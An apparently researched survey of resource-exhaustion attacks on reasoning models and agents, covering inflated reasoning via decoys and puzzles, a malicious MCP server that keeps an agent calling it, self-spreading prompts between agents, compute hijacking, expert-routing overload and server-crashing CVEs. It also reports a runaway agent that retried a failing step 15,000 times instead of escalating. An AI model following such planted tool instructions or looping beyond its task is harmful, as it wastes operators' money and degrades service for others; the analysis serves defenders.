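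"Infinite thinking", in the paper's subtitle, goes well beyond what the team measured. They stopped every reply at 4,096 tokens and counted total output, without separating reasoning from the answer. That limit is low for a reasoning model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6,407 tokens on SimpleBench, a set of questions that they treat as normal use. A budget of 10,000 tokens also covers only two full-length replies and some short ones, so the models that were successfully attacked within that budget took little effort. The team did show that an outsider can find prompts that trigger long replies for a few cents. In a separate test on their own servers, Li and colleagues allowed longer replies, and ten of these prompts a minute badly slowed the service.

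ThinkTrap's prompts transfer poorly between models. Those made for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned by DeepSeek produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models, and mostly fewer than 800 on four unrelated ones. They worked much better on models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek-R1 data, which suggests that the weakness comes from that training and not from the underlying model. OverThink's decoys transferred better. A decoy optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than one optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself (10.5-fold). A likely reason is that a decoy is a real problem that any reasoning model has to work through, whereas a ThinkTrap prompt exploits a quirk of one model.

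POT (2025), another black-box search, optimises natural-language prompts directly and uses the length of the victim's reasoning as feedback, according to Liu and colleagues. CatAttack (Rajeev and colleagues, 2025) adds an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about how much cats sleep, to the user's question. The attacker finds these sentences on a substitute model and reuses them on the target. CatAttack mainly harms accuracy. Kumar and colleagues report that the sentences more than tripled the odds of a wrong answer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, CatAttack averaged 4,628 output tokens, far fewer than plain competition mathematics problems did.

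### Training a model to write expensive puzzles

ThinkTrap and POT, like the genetic search for sponge examples, have to wait for each reply, so they slow down as their prompts produce longer replies. Liu and colleagues found on their own server that the time for one reply rose from 23 seconds to 191 as the prompts grew stronger. ReasoningBomb avoids the wait by predicting the length of the reasoning from the prompt alone.

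Its attacker has an ordinary subscription with a fixed fee and a quota of messages, or several subscriptions, and stays within the rules of each. Since the quota counts messages and not tokens, the attacker wants each message to cause as much work as possible while looking natural. Liu and colleagues also want it short, because they measure amplification against the attacker's own input:

A = (L_rp + L_out) / L_in

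If the provider caps generation at L_cap tokens, the ratio A cannot exceed L_cap / L_in, so when two prompts both reach the cap, the shorter one has the higher ratio. The ratio is a weaker guide to the provider's bill, because a 60-token and a 180-token prompt that both produce 18,000 tokens cost the provider almost the same.

The attacker first runs many prompts through an open model and records how long it reasons on each. A small neural network then learns to predict that length from the model's internal state just after it has read the prompt. The predictions are rough but good enough to train on. They correlate with the true lengths at 0.56 on prompts outside the training set, and at about the same level on a different model. They put two prompts in the right order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

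The puzzle writer starts as Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model from Alibaba. After some practice on short puzzles, it goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards long predicted reasoning and variety within each batch of eight puzzles. Puzzles over the length limit earn no reward, and a penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the language natural. Without the variety reward, the writer ended up producing nearly the same puzzle every time, and a provider could partly handle these repeats from its cache.

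Liu and colleagues tested ten models, eight of them reasoning models. The table gives average output, including reasoning, for the version limited to 256 prompt tokens. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. The untrained writer is Qwen3-8B without the reinforcement learning.

| Model | SimpleQA | AIME 2024 | Untrained writer | ReasoningBomb |
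|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 13,057 | 21,538 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 12,662 | 12,369 | 24,024 |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 19,328 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 4,785 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 15,580 | 21,646 |
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 12,201 | 18,759 |

Reasoning tokens alone averaged 19,263 across the eight reasoning models. The abstract reports six to seven times the output of "benign queries", a baseline that averages SimpleQA and SimpleBench. The increase is 16-fold over SimpleQA alone but only 1.6-fold over AIME. The abstract's amplification ratio of 287 comes from a different version, limited to 128 tokens, whose prompts averaged 60 tokens and produced 17,096. The 256-token version has a ratio of 104.

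ReasoningBomb's training adds less to its effect than the use of puzzles does. Hard puzzles written by an ordinary language model, without that training, already drew 13,904 tokens on average, and ReasoningBomb improves on that by 35%. Crabs, an attack that splits a question into a tree of sub-questions, drew 32,285 tokens from Claude 4.5, more than any version of ReasoningBomb, though its prompts are thousands of tokens long.

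Kumar and colleagues measured a 14.6-fold increase on o1 from their attack, OverThink, and a 1.12-fold increase from ReasoningBomb. Liu and colleagues, who developed ReasoningBomb, reported an amplification of 287 for their attack and about 6 for OverThink. These gaps probably reflect the settings more than the attacks. ReasoningBomb's puzzles are meant to be the user's question, and a model would probably not solve one that appeared in a retrieved page. The amplification ratio counts the whole retrieved text as input, which lowers OverThink's score even though the attacker does not pay for that text.

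### Telling an attack from a hard question

Many of the attacks in the previous section are easy to detect, since Engorgio's prompts are gibberish and a looping answer repeats itself. Liu and colleagues tested detection on Qwen3-32B. They filtered prompts for improbable text and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judge whether each prompt seemed designed to cause excessive reasoning. GPT-4o also judged the first 2,000 tokens of each reply. Together the checks caught every Engorgio and Crabs prompt, but only 1.6% of the prompts from ReasoningBomb's 512-token version. They also flagged 1.1% of ordinary AIME questions.

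Those last two figures are so close because the checks have almost no evidence to tell an attack from an honest request. People do send logic puzzles that take 20,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues state formally that the best possible detector's error shrinks only as the distribution of attack traffic moves away from that of ordinary traffic, so an attacker who stays close to ordinary traffic is hard to catch. A stronger judge than GPT-4o might do better, but it would still have to infer the sender's intent from text that an honest sender could have written. A provider that refuses or cuts off such requests also turns away the people who pay for a reasoning model because they have hard problems.

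The argument is weaker for whole accounts than for single prompts, because few honest users send only costly puzzles until they reach their quota. Liu and colleagues tested detection on one request at a time, and their attacker can spread the puzzles over several accounts, so it is unclear how well a provider could spot this pattern.

Li and colleagues tried to stop ThinkTrap by ending replies that repeated four-token sequences too often. This delayed the collapse of their test server by only a few dozen prompts, because the replies repeated the same ideas in different words. The team did not test a filter on the prompts. ThinkTrap's search for prompts does not reward readable text, so a filter for improbable prompts might catch them, although Liu and colleagues class the attack as stealthy.

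An OverThink attack is hard to notice because the model still answers correctly. The user is satisfied, the agent's program passes its tests, and quality monitoring shows nothing wrong. Only the number of reasoning tokens changes, and the person reading the answer may never see it. The three commercial and open guardrails that Kumar and colleagues tried flagged none of the decoys. Such tools are designed to detect harmful content or attempts to override the model's instructions, and a mathematics exercise is neither.

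OverThink has a weakness that ReasoningBomb lacks, because its decoy is unrelated to the user's question. Kumar and colleagues accept that a check for this mismatch could catch the attack, as could a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, where the decoy is worked out in full. They had GPT-4o strip irrelevant material from the retrieved text. This removed the extra reasoning when the decoy was woven into the page, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30% because useful facts were removed too. With the generic decoy, the extra reasoning remained and accuracy dropped to zero. Paraphrasing the page held reasoning to 1.5 times its normal level or less but lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, so the team's conclusion that common defences are "largely ineffective" is too strong for paraphrasing. These tests were small, so the accuracy figures are rough.

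*CODE* (2026) criticises attacks of this type for working only at the surface. It instead plants contradictions in the documents that a system retrieves, for the model to deliberate over. Contradictions about the user's own subject would presumably pass a relevance check. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker with access to the training process can also build in a hidden trigger that lengthens reasoning.

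### Newer models and effort settings

Most of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, including all ten in the ReasoningBomb tests and all eight in ThinkTrap's. Only the revised version of OverThink includes newer models. Its coding-agent tests include GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, and in a small test with 15 pairs of images, irrelevant visual detail increased the amount of reasoning 1.5-fold on Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.7-fold on Kimi K2.6.

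Kumar and colleagues also argue that newer models are more vulnerable. On FreshQA, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, against 1,710 for Claude 3.7. The researchers do not report how many Fable 5 uses on the same questions without a decoy, so the increase may only reflect longer reasoning in general. They report both figures for OpenAI's models, and the results are mixed. From o3-mini to GPT-5, the total under attack rose from 2,180 to 3,610 on FreshQA but fell from 4,900 to 2,940 on SQuAD.

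Many services now let the caller choose an *effort* level, which steers how much the model reasons, or set a *thinking budget*, which limits the number of reasoning tokens. Kumar and colleagues compared effort levels on o1 only:

| Effort setting on o1 | No decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 (14.3×) |
| Medium | 750 | 7,310 (9.7×) |
| High | 810 | 10,180 (12.6×) |

Under attack, the bill at low reasoning effort was half the bill at high effort, but the attack still multiplied the cost at every level. An operator who chooses low effort to save money is still exposed, at least on o1. The main experiments on ReasoningBomb and ThinkTrap do not compare effort levels. None of the three papers reports testing a thinking budget, or different effort levels on a model released in 2026.

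## How do agents get caught in expensive loops?

An operator can limit attacks that stretch a single answer by capping its length. But an agent takes many steps, and the end-of-sequence token ends only the current one. In the basic loop, the run continues until the model replies without calling a tool, though developers can add a limit on steps, time or spending. If each step can produce up to M tokens, a run of n steps can produce up to nM.

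An agent's model decides whether to take another step or give a final answer based on the text in its context, much of which comes from tools. An error message, a partial result or a list of further sources can prompt another step, whether or not somebody planted it. MITRE gives examples of planted directives, such as summarising the same text 1,000 times or searching the internet for something the agent could read locally. It also lists ways to start a loop, such as feeding the agent recursive definitions or asking it for code that never finishes running. SC Media reports a simulation by the security company Forcepoint in which results from a poisoned source kept listing more topics to research, and the agent made 500 calls before it reached the test's limit.

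### What it costs to re-read the conversation

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent software has to send it the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose a run starts with c tokens of context (the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request) and each turn adds d tokens (the model's tool call and the tool's result). The first turn reads c tokens, the second reads c + d, and turn k reads c + (k − 1)d. Over n turns the model therefore processes

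c + (c + d) + … + (c + (n − 1)d) = nc + dn(n − 1)/2

input tokens. The nc term grows in proportion to the number of turns, while the other term grows roughly with its square. In a long run the squared term takes over, and doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the input.

The table applies this to a run that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per turn, at Claude Opus 5.5's input price of $4 per million tokens. It excludes output costs.

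| Turns | Input tokens processed | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 145,000 | $0.58 | $0.10 |
| 100 | 5.95 million | $23.80 | $1.60 |
| 200 | 21.9 million | $87.60 | $5.17 |

Only 209,000 of the 21.9 million tokens in the last row are new text. The model has read all the others before.

An agent's context can grow only until it reaches the model's maximum length. The agent then either fails or shortens its history, for example by replacing old steps with a summary. If it keeps shortening the history just enough to fit, every later turn costs about as much as the most expensive one so far, and the total bill keeps rising at about its highest rate.

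OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, as quoted by SC Media, illustrates this growth with a session in which the cost of a turn rises from roughly $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rises by the same amount each turn, the average turn costs about 25 cents and the session about $25. At Opus 5.5's input price, these figures would describe a run that starts with 250 tokens and adds about 1,260 per turn. An agent's tool descriptions alone can easily exceed 250 tokens, so the first-turn cost is unrealistically low, though this hardly affects the total.

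The total depends more on how the cost per turn grows between the first turn and the last. If it grew by a constant percentage, about 6.5% per turn, the session would cost about $8. If the agent read a large document near the beginning, most turns would cost close to 50 cents and the session could approach $50. The $25 figure assumes that each turn adds a similar amount of text, which is reasonable for an agent that keeps making the same kind of call.

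OWASP is concerned that no single request in such a session triggers a rate limit, while the total cost of many simultaneous or long sessions reaches hundreds of dollars. Under the linear assumption, 12 sessions of 100 turns would cost $300, as would one session of about 350 turns if the model's context window were large enough.

*Prompt caching*, a discount on text that the provider has already processed, lowers these costs. On Opus 5.5, text costs $4 per million tokens the first time and $0.20 per million on every later turn. The last column of the table assumes that every re-read uses the cache and ignores any surcharge for storing the text. Under these assumptions, the 100-turn run is about 15 times cheaper. The cached cost still has a squared term, so going from 100 turns to 200 multiplies it by 3.2.

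The discount also requires that the beginning of the context stay the same and that the next request arrive before the provider discards the stored text. An agent that rewrites its history or waits a long time for a tool may be charged the full price again.

Caching doesn't reduce the cost of output. If the model writes 300 tokens per turn, output adds $0.60 over 100 turns, which is 2.5% of the input cost without caching but 37% with it. An attacker whose victim uses caching therefore gains more from making the agent write than from making it re-read.

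### A tool that asks for one more call

Many agents reach their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to an agent. It describes in text what each tool does and what inputs it takes, and it returns the results. The model reads both the descriptions and the results, so whoever controls the server writes part of the model's context.

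Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, showed how such a server can run up an agent's bill and still do its job. Their attacker controls one MCP server but cannot change the model, the agent software or the user's question. The attack begins only when the agent calls the tool for an ordinary reason. It then runs in four stages:

1. The tool's description presents the job as a series of numbered segments. Each call has to include the segment number and a long list of numbers that serves no purpose.
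2. After a valid call, the server returns a notice that the work is in progress and that the agent should continue with the next segment.
3. If the model shortens the list, the server returns an error and the agent has to repeat the segment.
4. After the last segment, the server returns exactly the result that the original tool would have given.

The list makes each step long, and the segments make the agent take several steps. The user still gets the right answer, but later. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack that pushed agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions and often made the task fail, which a user would notice.

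Formally, the attacker looks for the server text θ that gives the largest expected number of output tokens while the task still succeeds often enough:

maximise E[C(θ)], subject to Pr[task succeeds] ≥ p_min

C is the number of tokens the model writes over the whole run. The team searched for good texts with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a version of the server's text, and each branch applies one of 16 small edits. A version earns credit if the model works through the segments in order, and only then can it earn more for long output. The search mostly explores versions that have scored well, but it also explores some it has rarely tried. The team saved successful versions as starting points for other tools and models.

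Zhou and colleagues tested six models on two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench (261 questions, 105 servers) and BFCL (203 questions, 80 servers). They allowed up to 16,384 output tokens per step. The table gives the ToolBench results. The success rate under attack counts a run only if the model both followed the segments with long output and completed the user's task.

| Model | Output tokens per question, normal → attack | Increase | Task success, normal | Attack and task both succeeded |
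|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 → 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 → 65,546 | 333× | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 | 483× | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 → 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 → 63,694 | 100× | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 → 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The 658-fold increase in the abstract comes from Mistral Large on BFCL, where output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. This is the largest multiple of the twelve results because Mistral Large writes very little when it isn't under attack, and its total under attack is the smallest of the twelve. The median multiple is about 244. The totals under attack vary much less than the multiples, from about 57,000 to 90,000 tokens.

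The 658-fold increase also counts only output tokens, although the paper describes it as an increase in cost. At Opus 5.5's output price, 57,255 tokens would cost $1.15, and 87 would cost less than a fifth of a cent. The attack appears to take about six tool calls, since Zhou and colleagues gave one of their comparison attacks six calls to match it. Six calls of about 9,500 tokens each, followed by a final answer, would also make the model re-read about 200,000 tokens. Without caching, this would add 80 cents, bringing the total to about $1.95 per question.

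The loop is short, but its steps are very long. An agent doing real work may well make more than six calls, so a limit on the number of steps might not be triggered. A normal tool call needs far fewer than 9,500 tokens, so the length of each step is easier to spot than the number of steps. Zhou and colleagues tested limits on calls and on total tokens. These capped resource use, but the attack usually still worked and used up most of the remaining budget.

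The search contributes less than the basic trick. The team's hand-written template, made without any search, already produced between 37,000 and 71,000 tokens per question on ToolBench. The search mainly made the attack more reliable, raising the success rate on Qwen-3-32B, for example, from 51.3% to 80.5%. An attacker without the skill or budget for the search could still do most of the damage.

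The long runs also increased energy use by a factor of roughly 100 to 560, and raised peak use of the memory set aside for the KV cache from typically under 1% to between 35% and 74%. The throughput of ordinary requests on the same machine fell by 35% to 66%, depending on the model and the task collection.

Zhou and colleagues had the models check their own behaviour and had two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, judge the full record of each run. Each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. As with OverThink's decoys, the text contains nothing harmful for the safety models to find. A simpler check, comparing the tool's description with an earlier, trusted version, might do better because it would show that the altered tool takes two inputs the original did not. This does not help if the server was already malicious when the operator first connected to it.

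The experiment has several limits. Zhou and colleagues ran it in a simulator built on Qwen-Agent, an open-source agent framework, and replaced live results with fixed placeholder values. Each task was one question that needed one tool. They discarded questions that a model often answered without calling the tool, so the results cover only what happens after an agent has chosen the attacker's server. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and all ran on the team's own hardware. The results therefore give no direct evidence about whether the commercial agents of late 2026 would refuse to write thousands of pointless numbers.

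The attacker also has to get the agent to choose the server. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewrites a tool's description to make agents more likely to call it, then adjusts what the tool returns to steer the agent towards an outcome the attacker wants. The paper reports some transfer to four other models without further tuning. The attacker still needs the operator to make the server available to the agent, so approving every server individually prevents most of these attacks.

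### Agents that infect each other or work for someone else

Some systems use several agents that pass messages to one another, for example one that plans, one that writes code and one that checks it. *CORBA* (2025) describes an attack that spreads through such a system and combines two effects. A *blocking* prompt keeps an agent producing repetitive junk instructions, wasting computation. A *contagious* prompt makes the agent reproduce the prompt in its reply, so neighbouring agents that receive the reply do the same.

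The paper treats the system as a network, with agents as points and message channels as links. Its definition states that every agent reachable from the first infected one becomes blocked after a finite number of steps. The number of steps depends on the layout. In a chain of ten agents, a prompt that starts at one end needs nine hand-overs to reach the other. If one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, the prompt can reach every agent in at most two hand-overs, wherever it starts.

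The definition assumes that every agent reproduces the prompt faithfully, but real models may not. If each agent in the ten-agent chain passed it on with 90% probability, the prompt would reach the far end only 39% of the time. In a densely connected system, the prompt has more routes to each agent, so a single agent that ignores it protects the others less.

Unlike the altered tool server, CORBA stops agents from finishing their tasks, so users notice the failure. Every infected agent also adds its own repeated model calls to the bill. Cleaning up is harder too, because if an operator clears the prompt from one agent, an infected neighbour can send it back. The operator may have to stop and reset the whole group together.

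LeechHijack, another attack that Zhang and colleagues cover in their survey, inserts extra work into an agent's reasoning loop so that the attacker can use the computation. The agent does this work alongside the user's task, and its outputs continue to look normal. This is resource hijacking, like LLMjacking, but the victim's agent makes the calls from its usual location with its own credentials, so checking for logins from unfamiliar addresses would not detect the attack. Unlike a cost harvester, the attacker also has a reason to keep the extra work modest, because a sudden jump in the bill would expose it.

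### Loops without an attacker

Agents also get into loops on their own. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. An accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to other software services) in less than an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupting live business transactions.

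*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a post on the website of a company that runs its own agents, gives more detail, which it attributes to Mandiant's report. The agent's job was to reconcile anomalies in the ledger of a global financial-services provider. It reached a record with a corrupted null value in a field that should have held data, and the formatting tool it called failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or passing the problem to a person. It also had permission to write to the provider's internal billing databases, which Churchill argues is why the loop could disrupt real transactions as well as waste money.

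The figures work out to at least four calls a second, at no more than about $3.33 each. At Opus 5.5's input price, $3.33 buys more than 800,000 tokens. A single agent that waits for each reply could not process that much text four times a second. The calls therefore probably ran in parallel, or many of them went to paid services other than a language model. Either way, the growing context in the formula above does not by itself explain the bill.

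Spending alerts can be too slow to catch a loop. InfoQ (2026) explains that Amazon's cloud logs record a call to a model within minutes, while its cost appears in the billing data a day later. A team that watches only its billing data would learn of a one-hour loop long after it had ended. InfoQ also traces the DN42 incident, which involved another runaway agent, to a single credential that let the agent create unlimited cloud resources with no spending limit.

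Zhang and colleagues cite Shapira and colleagues (2026), who found that agents with access to an operating system may start background processes with no clear condition for ending. These processes can keep using the server after the agent has moved on to something else.

Expensive loops seem to be a small part of the accidental damage that agents do. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, lists 137 incidents in which an agent damaged a real system, lost money or took unauthorised actions. Its text counts 19 incidents of financial harm, a category that includes losses by trading agents, and 65 of deleted data and code. Its chart shows 10 and 69 instead. The list probably misses many loops, since a company that loses a few hundred dollars to one has little reason to publicise it.

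In Mandiant's case, the trigger was one bad record that reached the agent in the normal course of its work. Someone who can send records to such an agent, for example by submitting invoices, might be able to plant a similar one on purpose. A large company had given the agent access to paid services and live financial data, and nothing stopped it before it had spent $50,000. An attacker who finds a system like that does not need a carefully optimised prompt.

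The case is much weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could cause the same loop deliberately. An attacker would have to know or guess which malformed value breaks the formatting tool, and that the agent retries after the failure. Both are hard to learn from outside the company. A single case also cannot show how many other agents would have looped, because agents that stop at a corrupted value do not appear in incident reports.

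*Beyond Max Tokens* reports the effect across hundreds of questions and six models, but only in a simulator. At Opus 5.5's prices, the attack would cost the victim about $2 per question, so the altered server would have to handle about 26,000 questions to cause $50,000 of damage. An attacker would need a tool that many agents use, or one that a busy company calls all day without closely checking the cost of each run.

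## How does one attacker slow the service for everyone else?

The attacks described so far make one request use more resources. They also slow other users' requests because a server decodes many requests together as a batch. In the simplest scheme, the server finishes the entire batch before starting the next, so a 300-token answer waits for a 32,000-token answer in the same batch. Modern engines such as vLLM use *continuous batching*, in which the next request in the queue joins the batch as soon as a place becomes free. Short answers then no longer have to wait for long ones to finish, but a long answer still keeps its place, and its share of the KV cache, until its last token.

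The number of places for open requests, or *slots*, is limited because each request takes up cache memory and makes each step a little slower for the others.

### Counting the slots

A rule from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the average number of slots in use:

slots in use = arrival rate × holding time

Suppose a server has 64 slots and receives 5 ordinary requests a second, each lasting 10 seconds. These fill 5 × 10 = 50 slots. An attacker then sends 10 requests a minute, each lasting 600 seconds. At one-sixth of a request per second, these need 1/6 × 600 = 100 slots. The ordinary and attack requests together need 150 slots, so the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts.

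These times are realistic. At 30 tokens a second, an ordinary 300-token answer takes 10 seconds and an 18,000-token answer takes 600. ReasoningBomb's puzzles led models to generate slightly more than 18,000 tokens on average.

The attacker's requests fill the 14 free slots in 84 seconds. If the server then keeps serving everyone in order of arrival, ordinary users end up with about 21 slots, and the server completes about two of the five requests they send each second. The other three join the queue. The attacker sends only 10 of the 310 requests that arrive each minute, about 3%, but takes two-thirds of the slots. Even 1.4 such requests a minute would fill the free slots.

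### Measurements on test servers

Li and colleagues tested their ThinkTrap prompts on two of their own servers. One ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned by DeepSeek, on four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti consumer graphics cards. The team sent it 100 attack prompts at 10 a minute and allowed each answer up to 32,768 tokens.

Latency rose steadily over the first 40 prompts, which took four minutes to send. The team infers that each prompt caused about four minutes of computation, after which the earliest answers began to finish. By the occupancy rule, 10 requests a minute lasting four minutes each should have kept the number of open requests at 40. The number probably kept rising because open requests slowed each other, so each stayed open longer. Memory use on the busiest card rose from at most 4 GB to 8 GB. After about 80 prompts the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or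 timed out. It still answered some requests afterwards, but very slowly, and its memory use climbed towards the next crash.

This server was too weak for the result to carry over to a commercial service. It still slowed markedly when the team cut off every answer at 256 tokens, and it stayed stable only when the limit was 128. Ten 256-token answers a minute come to about 43 tokens a second, so ten ordinary questions a minute would probably have slowed it too. It also ran on Transformers, a general-purpose research library, rather than a dedicated serving engine.

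The other server is a better test. It ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Huawei Ascend 910B data-centre chips with 64 GB of memory each. Its serving software handled requests in order of arrival. Ten attack prompts a minute eventually brought it down too, except when a scheduler rationed the computing each request received.

The paper's introduction reports more extreme figures, with latency up to 100 times normal and throughput as low as 1% of normal when a server with 16 Ascend processors received five attack prompts a minute. These figures are hard to check because the detailed account of the tests includes neither that server nor that rate. Li and colleagues also describe no ordinary traffic alongside the attack, so they did not directly measure the delay for other users.

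Liu and colleagues mixed ordinary and attack traffic on a simulated server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. They started with 100 short factual questions and replaced up to 10% of them with ReasoningBomb puzzles. The table gives the results with 10% puzzles.

| Output cap (tokens) | Ordinary requests completed per minute, no attack → attack | Change | Attack's share of computing time |
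|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 9.65 → 6.90 | −28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8K | 8.69 → 5.73 | −34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16K | 7.89 → 4.36 | −44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32K | 8.52 → 4.28 | −49.8% | 64.3% |

With the 32K cap, even 1% of requests took 20.7% of the computing time.

The figures in the last row are not quite consistent. If the attack takes 64.3% of the time, ordinary users' throughput should fall by 64%, not 50%. The sample is small, and the puzzles replaced ordinary questions. If some of those questions had unusually long answers, the remaining ones would have run faster than the original set. The rate without an attack also varies between caps in no clear order, which suggests a fair amount of noise.

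The simulated server handles one request at a time, which is unrealistic because a batching server would let short answers finish alongside a long one. Once a server is full, however, the throughput ordinary users lose depends on the attacker's share of slot time, whether there is one slot or 64. Batching matters more for delay, which the simulation did not report, and for servers with free slots, where a few long requests may not noticeably slow anyone.

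### Overloading one GPU out of several

An attacker can also slow other users' requests during prefill, before the model has written anything. Many large models use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which certain layers contain many separate networks, called *experts*, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B has 8 experts per layer and uses 2 for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 and uses 8.

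Operators usually spread the experts over several GPUs. After each of these layers the GPUs have to combine their results, so they all wait for the one with the most work. Developers train the router to spread tokens evenly, and with ordinary text it mostly does, but nothing forces it to once the model is in service.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, found that when a prompt repeats a single token, the router sends nearly all of it to the same few experts. They calculate the worst possible imbalance as

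min(k, E_d) / (k / D)

where k is the number of experts each token uses, D the number of GPUs and E_d the number of experts on each GPU. The top of the fraction is the most work per token that can land on one GPU, and the bottom is that GPU's fair share. With Mixtral on eight GPUs, each GPU holds one expert, so the busiest can have at most 1 / (2/8) = 4 times its fair share. With Qwen3 on eight GPUs, all eight chosen experts could sit on the same GPU, and the ratio could reach 8. The attacker cannot choose the experts or see where they are, so the actual imbalance is usually smaller.

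The team ran 13 models on vLLM, with batches of 16,384 input tokens taken from real conversations, and replaced half or all of the requests with attack prompts. When all the requests were attacks, the time to the first token rose by 20% to 148% on eight GPUs, according to the abstract, which delays the users queuing behind the batch. When half the requests were attacks, ordinary users in the same batch waited between 7% and 65% longer, with a median of 12%. The increase was at least 44% on the four Mixtral models and Llama 4 Scout, and at most 13% on the other eight.

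An attacker who must supply half of the input to slow others by about an eighth has far less leverage than one who takes two-thirds of the slots with 3% of the requests by making the answers long. The first attacker's leverage grows with the number of GPUs, though. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the delay in batches that were half attack input rose from 12% on 8 GPUs to 53% on 32.

Huang and colleagues also sent 20,000-token prompts to eight models on commercial services. The first token took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long to arrive for attack prompts as for normal ones, depending on the model. To avoid disrupting the services, the team sent the prompts about a minute apart and measured only its own requests, so the test does not show that any other customer waited longer. Something besides routing may also have contributed to the delay, since the first token from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B took at least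 2.4 times as long on a commercial service but only 1.2 times as long on the team's eight GPUs.

### Requests that crash the server

A flaw in the serving software can let an attacker take a server down with very little computation. If a request causes an error that the program does not handle, the process stops, and every other request it was working on fails too. The operator then has to restart it and reload the model into memory, which can take minutes for a large model. The attacker can send the same request again as soon as the server is back.

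Security researchers track such flaws under public identifiers called CVE numbers. The table lists three flaws from 2026, in vLLM and in Triton, Nvidia's software for serving models.

| Identifier | Affected versions | Trigger | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22773 | vLLM 0.6.4 up to but not including 0.12.0 | A malformed one-pixel image sent to an Idefics3 vision model | 0.12.0 |
| CVE-2026-44222 | vLLM 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0 | Text that imitates vLLM's internal marker for an image, with no image attached | 0.20.0 |
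| CVE-2026-24146 | Triton before r26.02 | A request that makes the server allocate memory without a proper limit | r26.02 |

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22773* states that the one-pixel image shuts down the whole server and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation. The text-only flaw arises because vLLM reads part of the user's text as a control marker and then looks up image data that does not exist. GCVE's *GHSA-hpv8-x276-m59f* (2026), a copy of the project's own advisory, states that a single request can trigger it and that the attacker does not need to log in. Both flaws affect only servers that run a vision model. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server* (2026) rates the Triton flaw as medium severity, and the UAE Cyber Security Council lists every version before r26.02 as affected.

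Some flaws stall a server without crashing it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026) describes one in vLLM, CVE-2025-62426, that let any logged-in user block other requests for long periods by setting an option in a chat request.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a flaw that lets a specially made series of requests crash a vLLM worker, which then stays down for all clients until someone restarts it. Many operators run vLLM as part of another product and may not realise that such a flaw affects them. Red Hat includes vLLM in three of its AI products.

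Operators often need more than one update to fix these vulnerabilities. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) describes a vLLM fix that, until version 0.13.0, left the server open to denial of service when the operator turned on a particular feature. In September 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) warned of further vulnerabilities in Triton versions up to 26.06, well after the r26.02 fix.

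### How large providers differ

A large provider spreads its traffic over many servers. If it has 100 servers like the one in the 64-slot example, all equally busy, it has 1,400 free slots. The attacker's 100 long requests would raise the provider's load from 78% to 80%, which users would hardly notice. Filling the free slots would take 140 such requests a minute, or 14 accounts sending 10 each. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price, 140 answers of 18,000 tokens would cost about $50 a minute, or $3,000 an hour. Someone using subscriptions could pay much less, but would need enough accounts to stay within the message quotas.

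The number of accounts an attacker needs grows in proportion to the provider's free capacity. The provider can also add machines or block the accounts, and fair scheduling can limit how much computing any one user gets. An attacker would need far fewer accounts to slow a company that runs an open model on one or two servers, which may well be busier than 78% at peak times.

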